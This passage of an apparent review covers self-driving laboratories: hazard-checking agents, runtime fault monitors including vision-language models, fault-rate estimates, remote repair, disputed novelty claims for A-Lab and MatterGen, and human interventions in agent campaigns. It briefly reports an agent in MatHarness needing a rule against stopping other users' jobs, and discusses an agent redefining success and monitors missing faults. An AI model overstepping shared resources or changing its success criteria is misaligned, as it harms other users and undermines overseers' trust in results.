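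El Agente Seguro, a chemical-safety agent that Kang, Leong and colleagues presented in a June 2026 preprint, is a candidate for this job. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* suggests that it could assess hazards before a person approves the campaign limits, which is a good time because the person can still change the plan. This is only a proposal, and the oxidant screen ran without El Agente Seguro, so it provides no results for the combined system on hardware or in simulation.

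A single assessment before approval is also a problem if the agent chooses new recipes during the campaign, because it would have to cover every combination of reagents, amounts and temperatures within the limits, including ones the agent has not yet proposed. The alternative is to assess each new recipe before anyone prepares it, just as the Toronto software already tests each injection.

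## Watching the experiment as it runs

A recipe can pass every check and still go wrong once the machines start. A pipette tip can fall off, or a robot can draw air from a well that the software lists as full. Monitors look for such faults while the experiment is running.

*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides these faults into explicit and implicit ones. An explicit fault produces an error code or a timeout, so software can stop the run, though the lab loses time and perhaps a sample. An implicit fault, or silent failure, raises no alarm and can mislead the agent's later choices.

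An explicit fault can also turn into a silent one. After a communication timeout, it may be unclear whether the device carried out all, part or none of the command. If the software repeats a dispense that had already happened, the well receives a double dose.

### What each signal can show

| Signal | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Device status | A pipette that detects no liquid | A plate reader with the wrong calibration, which still returns a number |
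| Weight or volume | A dispense that falls short | The right amount of the wrong liquid |
| Temperature | A heater that never reaches its setting | A sensor that has drifted by two degrees |
| Force | A vial jammed in its holder | A vial of the wrong compound, which lifts normally |
| Camera images | A missing pipette tip | Water left behind in a clear tip |
| Control samples | Contamination across a whole plate | An air bubble in a single test well |

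Device status takes almost no effort to collect, but it depends on the instrument's own sensors. Yang and colleagues give the example of an incubator, whose sensors need calibration at installation and then about once a year. If the temperature sensor has drifted, the display still shows the requested temperature, and detecting the error takes a second thermometer. Even when the sensor is accurate, the temperature may not be stable when the display first reaches its setting. One manufacturer advises waiting at least two more hours, so a sample recorded as "24 hours at 37 °C" may have spent the first two at a different temperature.

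Some pipetting robots measure the pressure in each channel as they draw up and dispense liquid. Hamilton's software compares the pressure over time with the expected curve for that type of liquid, which can reveal a blocked tip or air drawn into it. Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) note in *AEGIS* that such monitoring comes only with machines that cost roughly $100,000 to $300,000. The Opentrons OT-2, a cheaper robot that many academic laboratories use, has no pressure or liquid-level sensors. Laboratories that use it can instead weigh a vial before and after dispensing. Neither method would have caught the mislabelled oxidant stock.

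Detecting errors early matters most when the next step is slow. At A-Lab GPSS, dispensing powder takes about 19 minutes per sample, according to Fei and colleagues. If nobody notices at the balance that a sample received too little powder, the error shows up only after the 21-hour heating cycle, in the X-ray pattern, where it can look like a failed reaction.

Cameras can check the robot's work surface before a run as well as monitor the run itself. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) lists common setup mistakes, such as a plate in the wrong slot, the wrong tips or a missing reservoir. DeckCheck, an existing camera tool, looks for these mistakes by comparing pixels. According to its manual, it cannot flag a plate rotated by 180 degrees. In the quantum-dot experiment, that mistake would have assigned well H8's result to well A5.

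Control samples test the whole chain at once, from the stock solution to the analysis software. A well that should stay blank reveals contamination, and a well with a known result reveals drift. These controls work only if the protocol keeps them clean. Before a run, another part of AEGIS uses a language model to check the robot's program against 22 rules, one of which requires a fresh tip before the robot touches a blank control. Setty and colleagues found that two of 11 supposedly correct programs from the manufacturer's tutorials and protocol library reused tips in a way that could contaminate samples.

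Software can also look for suspicious patterns across samples. For example, Möller and colleagues' rule stops the flow reactor after five zero yields in a row. This works well if the chemistry seldom fails, as in the agent-run campaign. But in the human-directed campaign, just over half of the experiments gave zero yield. If those zeros had occurred at random, there would have been about a two-in-three chance of getting five in a row even with nothing broken.

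A single yield of zero can also be ambiguous. The first experiment in the agent-run campaign gave a yield of exactly zero, although the analysis was marked as passing. When the operator asked about it, the agent retrieved the raw spectrum and found no peak where the product's signal should have been. The zero was probably real, but the operator could not have established that from the status and yield alone.

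### Vision-language models as monitors

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so a laboratory can use one to check camera images without training a detector for every kind of fault. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used two small models, LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-Phi3, to look for hazards to people in a University of Liverpool laboratory that has three mobile robots. The team filmed a worker with and without a lab coat, and kneeling or crawling to imitate an accident, then replayed the recordings in simulation so that the tests put nobody at risk.

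Accuracy depended heavily on how the questions were worded. LLaVA-Phi3 was right 74% of the time when asked a yes-or-no question about whether the person was wearing a lab coat. Its accuracy rose to 97.5% when the software asked three questions, including an open one about the person's clothes, and searched the answers for words such as "white" and "coat". A similar approach, applied to the person's posture, detected accidents with 97% accuracy. The researchers chose the keywords after studying the models' answers, so accuracy may be lower in another laboratory.

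The accuracy figure from Munguia-Galeano and colleagues combines false alarms with missed accidents, and they do not report a separate false-alarm rate. Each posture check took 6.7 seconds, so one camera station could make about 540 checks an hour. If the system wrongly raised an alarm in 3% of checks on people who were standing or walking, it would produce about 16 false alarms an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce that number but delay the response to a real accident.

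In simulation, the system froze the mobile robots and played spoken warnings when the model detected a missing lab coat. If the worker still had no coat after ten minutes, the system alerted staff on Slack. The freeze worked every time the model detected the problem.

Moving robots to safety was harder. A robot's lithium battery could make a fire worse, so the system tries to drive the robots away. An infrared camera raises the alarm when a monitored spot passes a set temperature (55 °C in the tests). The model then looks at a map and chooses new positions. Across both models and two styles of map, the chosen positions were acceptable in 17 of 40 simulated fires. This fell to 11 of 40 when the models were given a list of every position on the map, and rose to 36 of 40 when the list included only safe positions.

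Ordinary software had made that shorter list by drawing safety zones around people and hazards, so it had already handled much of the task. The abstract's 95% success rate for these decisions also depends on the shorter list. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that the models cannot yet be trusted to make safety decisions on their own, though they may be useful for alerting people. The models were small, and newer ones may read maps better.

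#### Watching a pipette

A pipetting fault is harder to spot on camera than a lab coat, because the only evidence may be a few pixels of liquid. For AEGIS, Setty and colleagues pointed a webcam at an OT-2 pipetting robot and kept four images of each transfer, from drawing up the liquid to just after dispensing it. A simple statistical model, fitted to 26 normal transfers, scores how unusual each new one looks. Claude Opus 4.7 examines the unusual ones, and only its verdict can pause the robot. The researchers also tried sending Claude every transfer except the first six, which they used for calibration.

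They planted one fault per run and repeated each test five times.

| Planted fault | Liquid | Caught when Claude saw only unusual transfers | Caught when Claude saw every transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dispense | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| No tip | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested |

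Dye left in a tip is easy to see, but water in a clear tip is almost invisible from the side. Claude also struggled when the robot had drawn up nothing, because after dispensing, a tip that was never filled looks the same as one that has emptied correctly. The image of the tip on its way to the well is more informative, and the statistical model could use it. Claude wrongly paused the robot once, over a normal water transfer. With five runs per test, these rates are very uncertain. Three catches out of five are compatible with a true rate from 23% to 88%.

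When AEGIS did detect a fault, the robot stopped about 13 seconds after the failed dispense. The robot can pause only at certain points in its program. If it uses the same tip for several wells, it may reach the next well before the pause takes effect.

The statistical model did worse in a larger test on recorded images. It flagged 23 of 36 wells with planted faults (64%), including only one of the six with air bubbles, and six of ten normal wells (60%). At that threshold, its alarms were almost no help in telling faulty wells from normal ones.

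Setty and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.71 for this test, a measure that combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Flagging every well would have scored higher, at 0.88, because most of the test wells were faulty. The underlying scores were more useful than the alarms. They ranked a faulty well as more unusual than a normal one about 80% of the time, so a better threshold might help, but ten normal wells are too few to choose one with confidence.

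#### Watching a robot arm

*LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, could monitor whole robot tasks in simulation, such as pouring from a flask or closing a drying oven. The models judged from a sequence of images whether anything had gone wrong. They were right 47% to 60% of the time, which is close to guessing if success and failure are equally common. They identified the moment of failure at most 16% of the time.

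The researchers then trained a model on simulated failures, which raised these figures to 91% and 77%. With unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms, the trained model's accuracy fell to 71% for detecting a failure and 41% for finding when it happened. A real laboratory's objects and rooms are likely to be unfamiliar too, since all the training images were synthetic. When the trained model supervised a simulated robot and suggested corrections, the robot succeeded one to four more times in 25 attempts, depending on the task. Its best success rate at pouring rose from 32% to 48%.

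### How many faults slip through

Faults can be common in a long experiment even if each step is reliable. Suppose that a sample needs 200 steps and that one step in 1,000 goes wrong. The chance that at least one step fails is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

About 18% of samples therefore suffer a fault. If monitors catch 90% of the faults, one undetected fault remains for every 10,000 steps:

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

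A campaign of 350 samples has 70,000 steps and 70 faults. The monitors catch 63 of the faults, which leaves seven samples, or about 2%, with an undetected fault.

These rates are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If monitors caught only 64% of faults, as AEGIS's statistical model did on recorded images, about 24 samples would have an undetected fault. False alarms matter too. If the monitors wrongly flagged one good step in 1,000, they would raise about 70 false alarms, more than the 63 correct ones.

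The calculation assumes that faults are independent, meaning that one fault doesn't change the chance of another. Occasional bubbles are close to independent, but a mislabelled stock bottle affects every sample that uses it. The average could still be seven undetected faults per campaign if 49 out of 50 campaigns had none and all 350 samples were wrong in the other one. Monitors can also all miss the same kind of fault. They might catch every jam but no bubbles, and the undetected faults could then bias the data in one direction.

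An undetected fault rate of 2% matters when real successes are about as rare. In A-Lab GPSS's campaign, roughly 1% of the early proposals and 5% of the late ones succeeded. If the true hit rate is 2%, a campaign of 350 samples contains seven real hits and seven samples with undetected faults.

The harm depends on how the faults affect the measurement. If they only spoil samples, they will probably hide none of the seven hits, because each hit has a 2% chance of being affected. If they make poor samples look good, up to half of the apparent hits could be false. Agents that look for surprises may be especially vulnerable. One at A-Lab GPSS built a theory on a misread conductivity value. A sensible precaution is to remake every apparent hit from fresh ingredients. In this example that would take at most 14 extra samples, though it would not reveal a mislabelled bottle if the laboratory used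 the same bottle again.

#### Few published fault logs

Real fault rates would be better than assumed ones, but published fault logs and mean times between interventions are hard to find. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023) proposes measuring how long a laboratory runs, and how many commands it completes, without human input. In that team's experience, most failures happened while instruments were receiving or processing commands. Both measures help compare how often people must step in, but they count only faults that lead someone to intervene, so a laboratory could improve its score by switching off its monitors. Chen and colleagues ask laboratories to share logs that include failures, costs and experimental conditions as well as successful results.

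A few campaigns provide partial counts of faults, which exclude any that nobody noticed. Möller and colleagues completed 23 valid flow-reactor runs and lost three to analytical failures, and two of the 27 evaluations in their droplet campaign returned no measurement. The Toronto agent flagged two of 28 wells as probable failed transfers. These faults affected 7% to 12% of samples, somewhat below the roughly 16% that the illustrative monitors would catch. The counts are small and the experiments differ, but they suggest that the assumed fault rate is not absurdly high.

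### Getting a stopped laboratory running again

In the illustrative campaign, the monitors would correctly raise 63 alarms. If the campaign lasted 53 days, as A-Lab GPSS's did, that would be more than one a day, so someone would need a quick way to deal with them.

At Berkeley's A-Lab, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or a lack of ingredients halts the work. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the robots cannot always reset themselves. A graduate student gets an email and a Slack alert, sometimes in the middle of the night, and can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. Software commands may be enough to restart a paused robot, but to clear up a spill, someone has to go in or control a robot that can do it.

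Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested the second option. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, had people steer a robot arm with a 3D mouse while watching video from a camera on its wrist. The researchers staged three faults:

- A robot had stopped partway through moving a vial, and the operator had to finish the transfer.
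- A vial holder was missing, and the operator had to find it and put it in place.
- A robot had dropped a vial, and the operator had to pick it up at an angle and return it to a holder.

Six people with little experience of remote control made 86 attempts with two versions of the controller. One version used a single knob for all six directions of movement and rotation. The other used separate keys for two of the rotations, which made it easier to move the arm without tilting it by accident.

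| | All movements on one knob | Two rotations on separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 70.5% | 80.4% |
| Success rate for the interrupted transfer | 71% | 86% |

The separate keys also saved an average of 25.6 seconds per successful attempt. The time saving is better supported than the improvement in success, since roughly four more successes in 43 attempts could be chance. Even with the better controller, about one attempt in five failed. Failures included collisions, overextending the arm and pushing hard enough to trigger its force protection. In a real laboratory, a failed repair could damage equipment or spoil more samples.

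Practice helped in a second study, in which eight people steered the arm around obstacles to line up two markers. Fewer than half succeeded in their first two attempts, but all of them did by the sixth. The researchers then demonstrated routes to follow, and the average time for a successful attempt fell from 77 seconds to about 40. Because everyone had already practised without a route, the improvement could be due to the demonstrations, experience, or both.

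Wu and colleagues also demonstrated the arm cleaning up a simulated spill, tidying glassware and throwing away waste, but did not measure a success rate. They acknowledge that the groups were small and that the staged faults were simpler than real ones. The trials compared ways of steering the arm but did not compare remote repair with repair by a person at the bench. Operators knew before they began that something had gone wrong, so the results apply to repairing faults that someone has already detected.

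## Errors in analysing results, and how they enter the next cycle

Sensors and cameras can monitor how a laboratory handles a sample, but software can still misinterpret the measurement. Even with an accurate balance, a furnace that reaches its set temperature and a clean X-ray pattern, the result is wrong if the software matches the pattern to the wrong compound. A closed loop then chooses the next experiment using that incorrect identification.

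Researchers who report that a laboratory "made a new material" with a useful property make four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The instrument detected a signal | The signal stands clear of the noise, and a blank sample does not give it |
| The sample contains the intended substance | The signal fits that substance better than anything else that could have formed, including leftover ingredients |
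| The substance is pure enough to explain the property | The amounts of everything else in the sample, and a test of a purer sample or of the impurity alone |
| The substance is new to science | A search that covers close variants of known substances, and a stated difference from the nearest one |

A sample can pass one of these tests and fail the next. In one family of A-Lab GPSS samples, the intended spinel was present, but a persistent impurity left it unclear which compound carried the lithium. Peer reviewers can also miss a misidentified compound. In *Author Correction*, Granda, Donina and colleagues (2019) amended a *Nature* paper about a synthesis robot guided by machine learning because they had misidentified one compound.

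### A-Lab's 41 compounds

The longest dispute over such claims concerns how software and people read the results from the original A-Lab. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described 17 days in which the laboratory worked through a list of target compounds. Chemistry World (2024) reports the original count as 41 new compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71%. The machines themselves were fairly reliable, with an average error rate of about 3.9% over a year and a half.

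A-Lab did not yet have an agent. The team took its targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal properties. It kept only crystals missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of crystals chemists have reported making. Models trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes for each target, and robots mixed, heated and ground the powders.

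A neural network then named the compounds in each X-ray pattern, and a second program carried out a Rietveld refinement. This method calculates the pattern a proposed mixture would give, then adjusts details such as the spacing of the atoms and the share of each compound to match the measured pattern as closely as possible. If the target made up more than half of the sample by weight, A-Lab stopped working on that target. Otherwise, the ARROWS³ algorithm chose another recipe.

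According to the supplement by Szymanski and colleagues, the refinement program learned from eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide. Its training rewarded it for reducing the mismatch between calculated and measured patterns, so it was trained to make proposed compounds fit, but not to reject them.

#### The critique

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected on X soon after publication, then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University for a full reanalysis, published as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined the 41 products and two more that people had obtained by changing the procedure by hand, and concluded that none of the 43 was new.

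Seven of the 43 products contained less than half target material, according to A-Lab's own analysis. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four kinds of error in 35 of the other 36.

| Error | Compounds affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is so poor that it proves nothing | 18 |
| The fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows the ordering that separates the target from a known compound | 24 |
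| Other chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

The most common error comes from compositional disorder, in which different elements share the same set of positions in a crystal at random. In ordinary salt, for example, potassium can replace some of the sodium, forming a solid solution whose composition can vary continuously. Crystallographers describe a shared position as, say, 70% sodium and 30% potassium, but standard calculations cannot handle a fraction of an atom. The Materials Project therefore lists only ordered crystals, in which each element has its own positions. The ordered version of a known disordered material can then look like a new compound.

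Mg₃NiO₄ is a clear example. The predicted crystal has magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which should produce an extra X-ray peak near 21.1°. The measured pattern has no such peak. It fits a disordered solid solution of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. The spacing of the atoms even gives the proportions, because it changes almost in a straight line from one pure oxide to the other. The repeating unit measures 4.2140 Å in magnesium oxide, 4.1718 Å in nickel oxide and 4.2031 Å in A-Lab's sample, so the share of magnesium among the metal atoms is:

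(4.2031 − 4.1718) ÷ (4.2140 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.74

The recipe called for 0.75. The laboratory mixed and heated the right ingredients in the right proportions, but the product was a known material.

X-ray diffraction cannot always distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one. Another target, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, differs from a known lead compound only in having tin and antimony in separate positions. The ICSD lists the known, disordered compound as Pb₂SnSbO₆.₅, which is the same formula halved. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the two crystals give nearly the same pattern.

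Peak positions were little help to A-Lab's software either. For five lead-antimony oxides on the list, including this one, the repeating units of the target and its known relative differ in length by at most 0.5%. The software's predictions of crystal volume were off by 1.78% on average, or about 0.6% in length, so its typical error was larger than the difference it needed to detect.

Leeman and colleagues object more generally to looking only for confirmation. A good fit shows that the target could explain the pattern, but chemists should also try to explain it with known compounds and leftover ingredients. If those fit equally well, there is no reason to infer a new material. The critics' own fits are also limited, because they had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs without the instrument's settings, and they do not call these fits definitive.

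#### The reply and the 2026 correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team with Yan Zeng, had already answered Palgrave's first posts in December 2023 by publishing further data that, he argued, confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could refine the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not what the best human could do. That is a reasonable defence of the automation but a weaker defence of the claimed compounds, because identifying what A-Lab made depends on the quality of the refinement.

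Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the approach was worthy of a leading journal, but that a knowledgeable person would have to identify the products until software could handle elements that share positions.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction* in January 2026, almost 26 months after the paper. They withdrew one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been included in the training data by mistake. That left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. The team refined the patterns again by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 and judged four inconclusive. Outside reviewers checked this work. The success rate fell from 71% to 63%. The correction also says that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

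This set of 36 compounds differs from the 36 in the critics' table. That table includes the withdrawn compound and the two that people made by hand, but leaves out the seven products that contained less than half target material.

#### What the correction leaves in dispute

The correction withdraws the claim that all the compounds were new to science, without stating how many, if any, were. The corrected article acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

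The two sides also still disagree about what counts as making a target, so they could agree on what a sample contains and still differ over whether A-Lab succeeded. The corrected article counts a partly disordered version as a success if it has the same overall composition and crystal structure. It argues that computed databases represent every compound as ordered, so the ordered entry stands in for whichever version forms. Leeman and colleagues argue that the ordering was often the only difference between the predicted compound and a known one, so a disordered product does not confirm the prediction.

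This affects the paper's larger conclusion that calculations can identify materials worth trying to make. If the laboratory made a disordered version of the calculated, ordered crystal, the synthesis provides little evidence about whether the ordered crystal is stable. It does show that the software could find a workable recipe for that composition.

For some compounds, the two sides disagree about what the powder contains. According to the corrected article, each of the 36 patterns fits satisfactorily only if the target is included. The critics attribute several patterns to mixtures of known compounds. For KMn₃O₆, they found that a known layered oxide, K₀.₃MnO₂, reproduced the main peaks and was a likely product at A-Lab's temperatures. The reanalysis used the original X-ray patterns, so it could not resolve cases that X-rays cannot distinguish. Measuring the composition of purer samples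 would help resolve the disputed mixtures.

The review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* repeats A-Lab's original count of 41 new compounds made from 58 targets. An agent that searches the literature for precedents could pick up that figure without the correction.

### MatterGen and a compound from 1971

An error about novelty can begin before synthesis. MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures with requested properties, produced TaCr₂O₆ as a candidate for a new, very hard material. In 2025, Microsoft's team presented it as a proof of concept and reported the synthesis of a disordered version, in which tantalum fills one-third of the metal positions and chromium two-thirds.

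Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, traced the structure to a tantalum chromium oxide with equal amounts of the two metals, which chemists first reported in 1971. That compound was in the reference data the team used to check for novelty, and MatterGen's training data contained three ordered versions of it. Rotating one crystal by 90° makes the oxygen positions in the old and new structures match to within the measurement error, though they look different at first. Juelsholt argues that the novelty check failed because it could not reliably handle disorder or different ways of describing the same crystal.

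The reanalysis also changed the estimated composition of the sample. Microsoft's fit had set the thermal motion of every atom to zero, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated metal proportions. With realistic motion, Juelsholt found 43% tantalum instead of 33%, and 10% leftover chromium oxide by weight instead of 2%. The sample was therefore closer to the known compound than the prediction was. Juelsholt cautions that the published data lack details of the instrument, so this composition may also be slightly wrong.

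In the abstract, Juelsholt calls the material "identical" to the 1971 compound, which is too strong. The structure is the same, but the proportions differ, and nobody had reported the predicted ones before. As Juelsholt says, it is contentious whether a new composition in a known solid solution counts as a new material. It might count if the new proportions gave a better material, but the new sample was less resistant to compression than the known compound (169 GPa compared with 181 GPa).

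Juelsholt found no other known compounds among MatterGen's public predictions, apart from some iron-based oxides that Microsoft's team had itself flagged as probably disordered, so the case does not show that most of the predictions were already known. But a laboratory that received this target could have made it perfectly, identified it correctly and still wrongly reported it as new. Only a better search of known materials would have prevented that error.

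### How a wrong label steers the next experiment

Suppose a laboratory is comparing two recipes, A and B, and its software always repeats the one with the higher average yield so far. The true yield is 30% for A and 20% for B, but in the first test of B, the software mistakes a by-product for the target and records 60%.

The software now chooses B. If every later measurement is correct, B's average falls from 60% to 40%, 33%, 30% and then 28%, when the software returns to A. One wrong label has therefore led to four unnecessary experiments, which take three and a half days with a 21-hour heating cycle.

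The outcome is worse if the software misidentifies the by-product every time. B then scores 60% in every test, and the software never returns to A. If the laboratory also stops once a score reaches 50%, as A-Lab did, the campaign ends at once with a false success, so no later result can correct it.

A-Lab's search algorithm, ARROWS³, also used labels to decide which experiments to skip. If two sets of ingredients formed the same intermediate compounds at low temperature, it assumed they would also react the same way at higher temperatures and pursued only one. This could cut the number of experiments by up to 80%, but a wrong label could eliminate a good recipe.

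A labelling error could have stopped the search for CaFe₂P₂O₉, the only compound for which Leeman and colleagues marked none of their four errors. Five sets of ingredients formed the same two phosphates at 800 °C. Calculations showed that these phosphates had little tendency to react further, because forming the target from them would release only 8 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. A sixth set gave peaks that matched no known compound, so the ARROWS³ algorithm treated it as a separate route and selected it for further heating. At 900 °C, it formed a different intermediate, which would release 77 meV per atom in forming the target, and at 1,000 °C the target made up 75% of the sample. If the software had labelled the unfamiliar peaks as the usual two phosphates, ARROWS³ would have counted the sixth set as a repeat and might never have heated it again.

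Such mistakes can also spread between targets. A-Lab stored 88 reactions between pairs of compounds in a database and consulted it for every later search, so a wrong entry from one target could rule out recipes for another. The error can also enter an agent's written explanations, as it did at A-Lab GPSS.

### Catching a wrong result before the next cycle

Control samples work only if they resemble the cases likely to go wrong. Szymanski and colleagues tested their refinement program on mixtures of lithium carbonate and manganese dioxide, and it recovered the expected proportions of 56% and 44% reasonably well, but those two compounds are easy to tell apart. A harder control would be a known disordered compound, with its ordered version entered as the target. If the software had identified the sample as the target, the team would have found the problem before the campaign began.

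A second measurement helps if it detects something the first one misses. When one A-Lab target failed to form, the researchers measured the elements in the powder and found 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom instead of 0.66. Much of the phosphorus had evaporated. The same measurement could not have exposed the error with Mg₃NiO₄, because the ordered and disordered forms contain the same elements in the same proportions. It also averages over the whole powder, which can mislead if the sample is a mixture.

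For molecules in solution, *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (2024) pairs mass spectrometry with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). Because NMR is sensitive to how atoms are connected, it can often distinguish isomers, which have the same mass. But the two methods can disagree, so the laboratory needs a rule for handling conflicting results. The safest rule is to withhold the result from the optimiser or agent until someone has resolved the conflict.

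Independent reanalysis is powerful but often slow. A-Lab's manual refinements did not influence its choice of experiments, and the correction appeared long after the campaign had ended. To protect the next cycle, a second program would have to analyse the pattern within hours, using a different list of candidates. People could then concentrate on results where the two analyses disagree and on any result that would end a campaign. Reanalysis also depends on access to the data. Juelsholt could download Microsoft's pattern and fitting file, which is how the zero thermal motion was discovered, whereas A-Lab's critics had to work from pictures of graphs.

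Reporting uncertainty can keep a loop from relying too heavily on a doubtful label. A-Lab's neural network analysed each pattern 100 times, with a random half of certain connections switched off each time. A-Lab used the share of runs that agreed on a compound as the confidence in that compound. But this measures confidence only among the compounds on the network's list, not the chance that the list is incomplete. If the true compound is missing, all 100 runs may agree on the same wrong one.

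The uncertainty must also reach the software that chooses the next experiment. In the two-recipe example, an entry of "20 to 60%, with an overlapping by-product" would have justified repeating the measurement before favouring B.

### An agent that can decline to give a value

Sometimes the best answer is no number at all. Wakabayashi and Ogawa (2026), in *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories*, built an agent that can give this answer, and tested it on archived measurements of 203 gallium oxide films. An earlier closed-loop campaign had grown the films and used their Urbach energy as a measure of quality. Below a certain photon energy, a perfect crystal would absorb almost no light, but disorder in a real film leaves a tail of weak absorption. The Urbach energy describes how slowly this tail fades:

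ln *α* = *E* ÷ *U* + *C*

Here *α* is the absorption, *E* the energy of the light, *U* the Urbach energy and *C* a constant. An ordinary program plots ln *α* against *E*, searches for a straight section just below the absorption edge and calculates *U* from its slope. It accepts the section only if *R*², which measures straightness and has a maximum of 1, is at least 0.995.

The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, examines each spectrum and the program's result. It can accept the value, adjust the fitting settings up to three times, or report that no reliable value exists. It cannot change the spectrum or the definition of the Urbach energy, and the ordinary program still calculates every number.

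| Outcome | Films |
|---|---|
| The program gave a value and the agent accepted it | 183 |
| The program failed and the agent recovered a value | 16 |
| The program failed and the agent gave no value | 4 |

The spectrum of one of the four films without a value had several bends and no clear edge. The agent tried the permitted adjustments and then declined to report a number. This is more useful than inventing one, because the laboratory can repeat the measurement or treat the value as missing.

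The recovered values are harder to judge, because Wakabayashi and Ogawa did not check them against an independent measurement. For nine of the 16, the agent only lowered the required *R*², to between 0.989 and 0.994. A fixed threshold of 0.989 would have produced values for those nine without an agent, although it might have changed the results for other films. The agent did test whether small changes in the settings changed the value. For one recovered film, it reported 519 meV, and nearby settings gave 519 to 558 meV. That range would be worth passing to the optimiser along with the value.

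The larger gap is that the test does not show, as Wakabayashi and Ogawa acknowledge, whether the agent can recognise a calculation that finishes normally but gives a wrong answer. The agent accepted all 183 films for which the program gave a value, but a system that approved everything would have done the same.

Such errors can easily pass the test for straightness. Suppose that a film's true Urbach energy is 100 meV, but the program counts some reflected light as absorbed. If this adds a constant equal to the true absorption at the low end of the default fitting range, the program reports about 167 meV, and the line is still almost straight, with an *R*² of about 0.998. A better test would plant errors of this kind in some of the spectra and count how many of those the agent accepts. The agent also saw each film in a fresh session, so it could not have noticed an instrument drifting from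 one film to the next.

### Code that an agent writes during a campaign

Wakabayashi and Ogawa's agent supervises a program that people wrote in advance, whereas SynAgent writes its own analysis programs after seeing the first data. Before adding a program to its library, SynAgent tests it on the measurement it was written for. It gets up to three attempts in all to write a program that passes. The program that calculates the campaign's objective then stays the same until the campaign ends.

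Keeping that program fixed is sensible because it stops the agent from redefining success halfway through, but it also means that a mistake in the program would affect every film. Takahara and colleagues say that the self-test is the only automatic check on the code's correctness. In their campaign, it ran on a film with a peak ratio of 0.001, meaning that one of the two peaks the program had to measure was a thousandth as strong as the other. Passing showed that the code ran on this film, but not that it would measure a well-ordered one correctly. The programs' results did agree with a manual analysis of the same data, which is better evidence, but that comparison was not part of the loop.

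In PUDA, people review the drivers that move the machines before an agent can use them. Analysis code needs a similar review because it can redirect a whole campaign, even though it doesn't control the machines. Takahara and colleagues suggest that people or specialised agents could check the programs and the main agent's judgements. As with the code reviewer in MARS, an agent built on the same model as the main agent should not be the only check.

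The laboratory could also easily test the code on data with known answers. For SynAgent, these could be simulated X-ray patterns with peak ratios of 0.1, 1 and 50, plus one with a stray peak from another compound inside the program's search range. The last pattern matters most because the program picks the highest point near each expected position, which could be the stray peak. These tests would take no instrument time, and the laboratory could repeat them whenever the agent changed the code.

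## What people still did in campaigns described as autonomous

The usual measure of autonomy is the number of interventions, meaning acts by a person that change, repair, approve or stop a campaign after it has begun. This count leaves out everything people do before the start, such as preparing test patterns for an agent's analysis code, as well as routine labour such as mixing stock solutions and loading plates.

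### One-time fixes and recurring decisions

*MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists every human intervention in one long campaign. MatHarness is a group of agents that does materials research entirely by computer, from the first idea to the manuscript. The agents studied copper-zinc alloys, which industry uses as catalysts for making methanol. They calculated whether molecules that stick to the alloy's surface pull zinc up to it or push zinc down into the metal. The agents made 13,679 tool calls, and people intervened 16 times.

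| Type of intervention | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | 1 | The research question |
| Technical correction | 3 | A rule against stopping other users' jobs on shared processors |
| Constraint on the method | 1 | Reject any energy shift above 0.5 electronvolts (eV) |
| Steering the goal | 2 | Widen the question to include the shape of the surface |
| Decision at a fork | 9 | Accept calculations that had not fully converged |

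The researchers divide the total into two parts:

total interventions = one-time capability building + decisions that recur in each run

The three corrections and the constraint were one-time interventions. The team saved each of these four fixes as a reusable skill, and none of the problems came back during the campaign. The other 12 interventions were recurring. Fei, Li and colleagues expect the number of one-time interventions per campaign to shrink towards zero when averaged over many campaigns, and they treat the recurring ones as the true measure of autonomy.

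The distinction is useful, but even if the saved skills worked perfectly, ten similar campaigns would need 4 + (10 × 12) = 124 interventions, an average of 12.4 per campaign instead of 16. The team has reported only one campaign, so nobody knows whether the next one would bring new technical problems.

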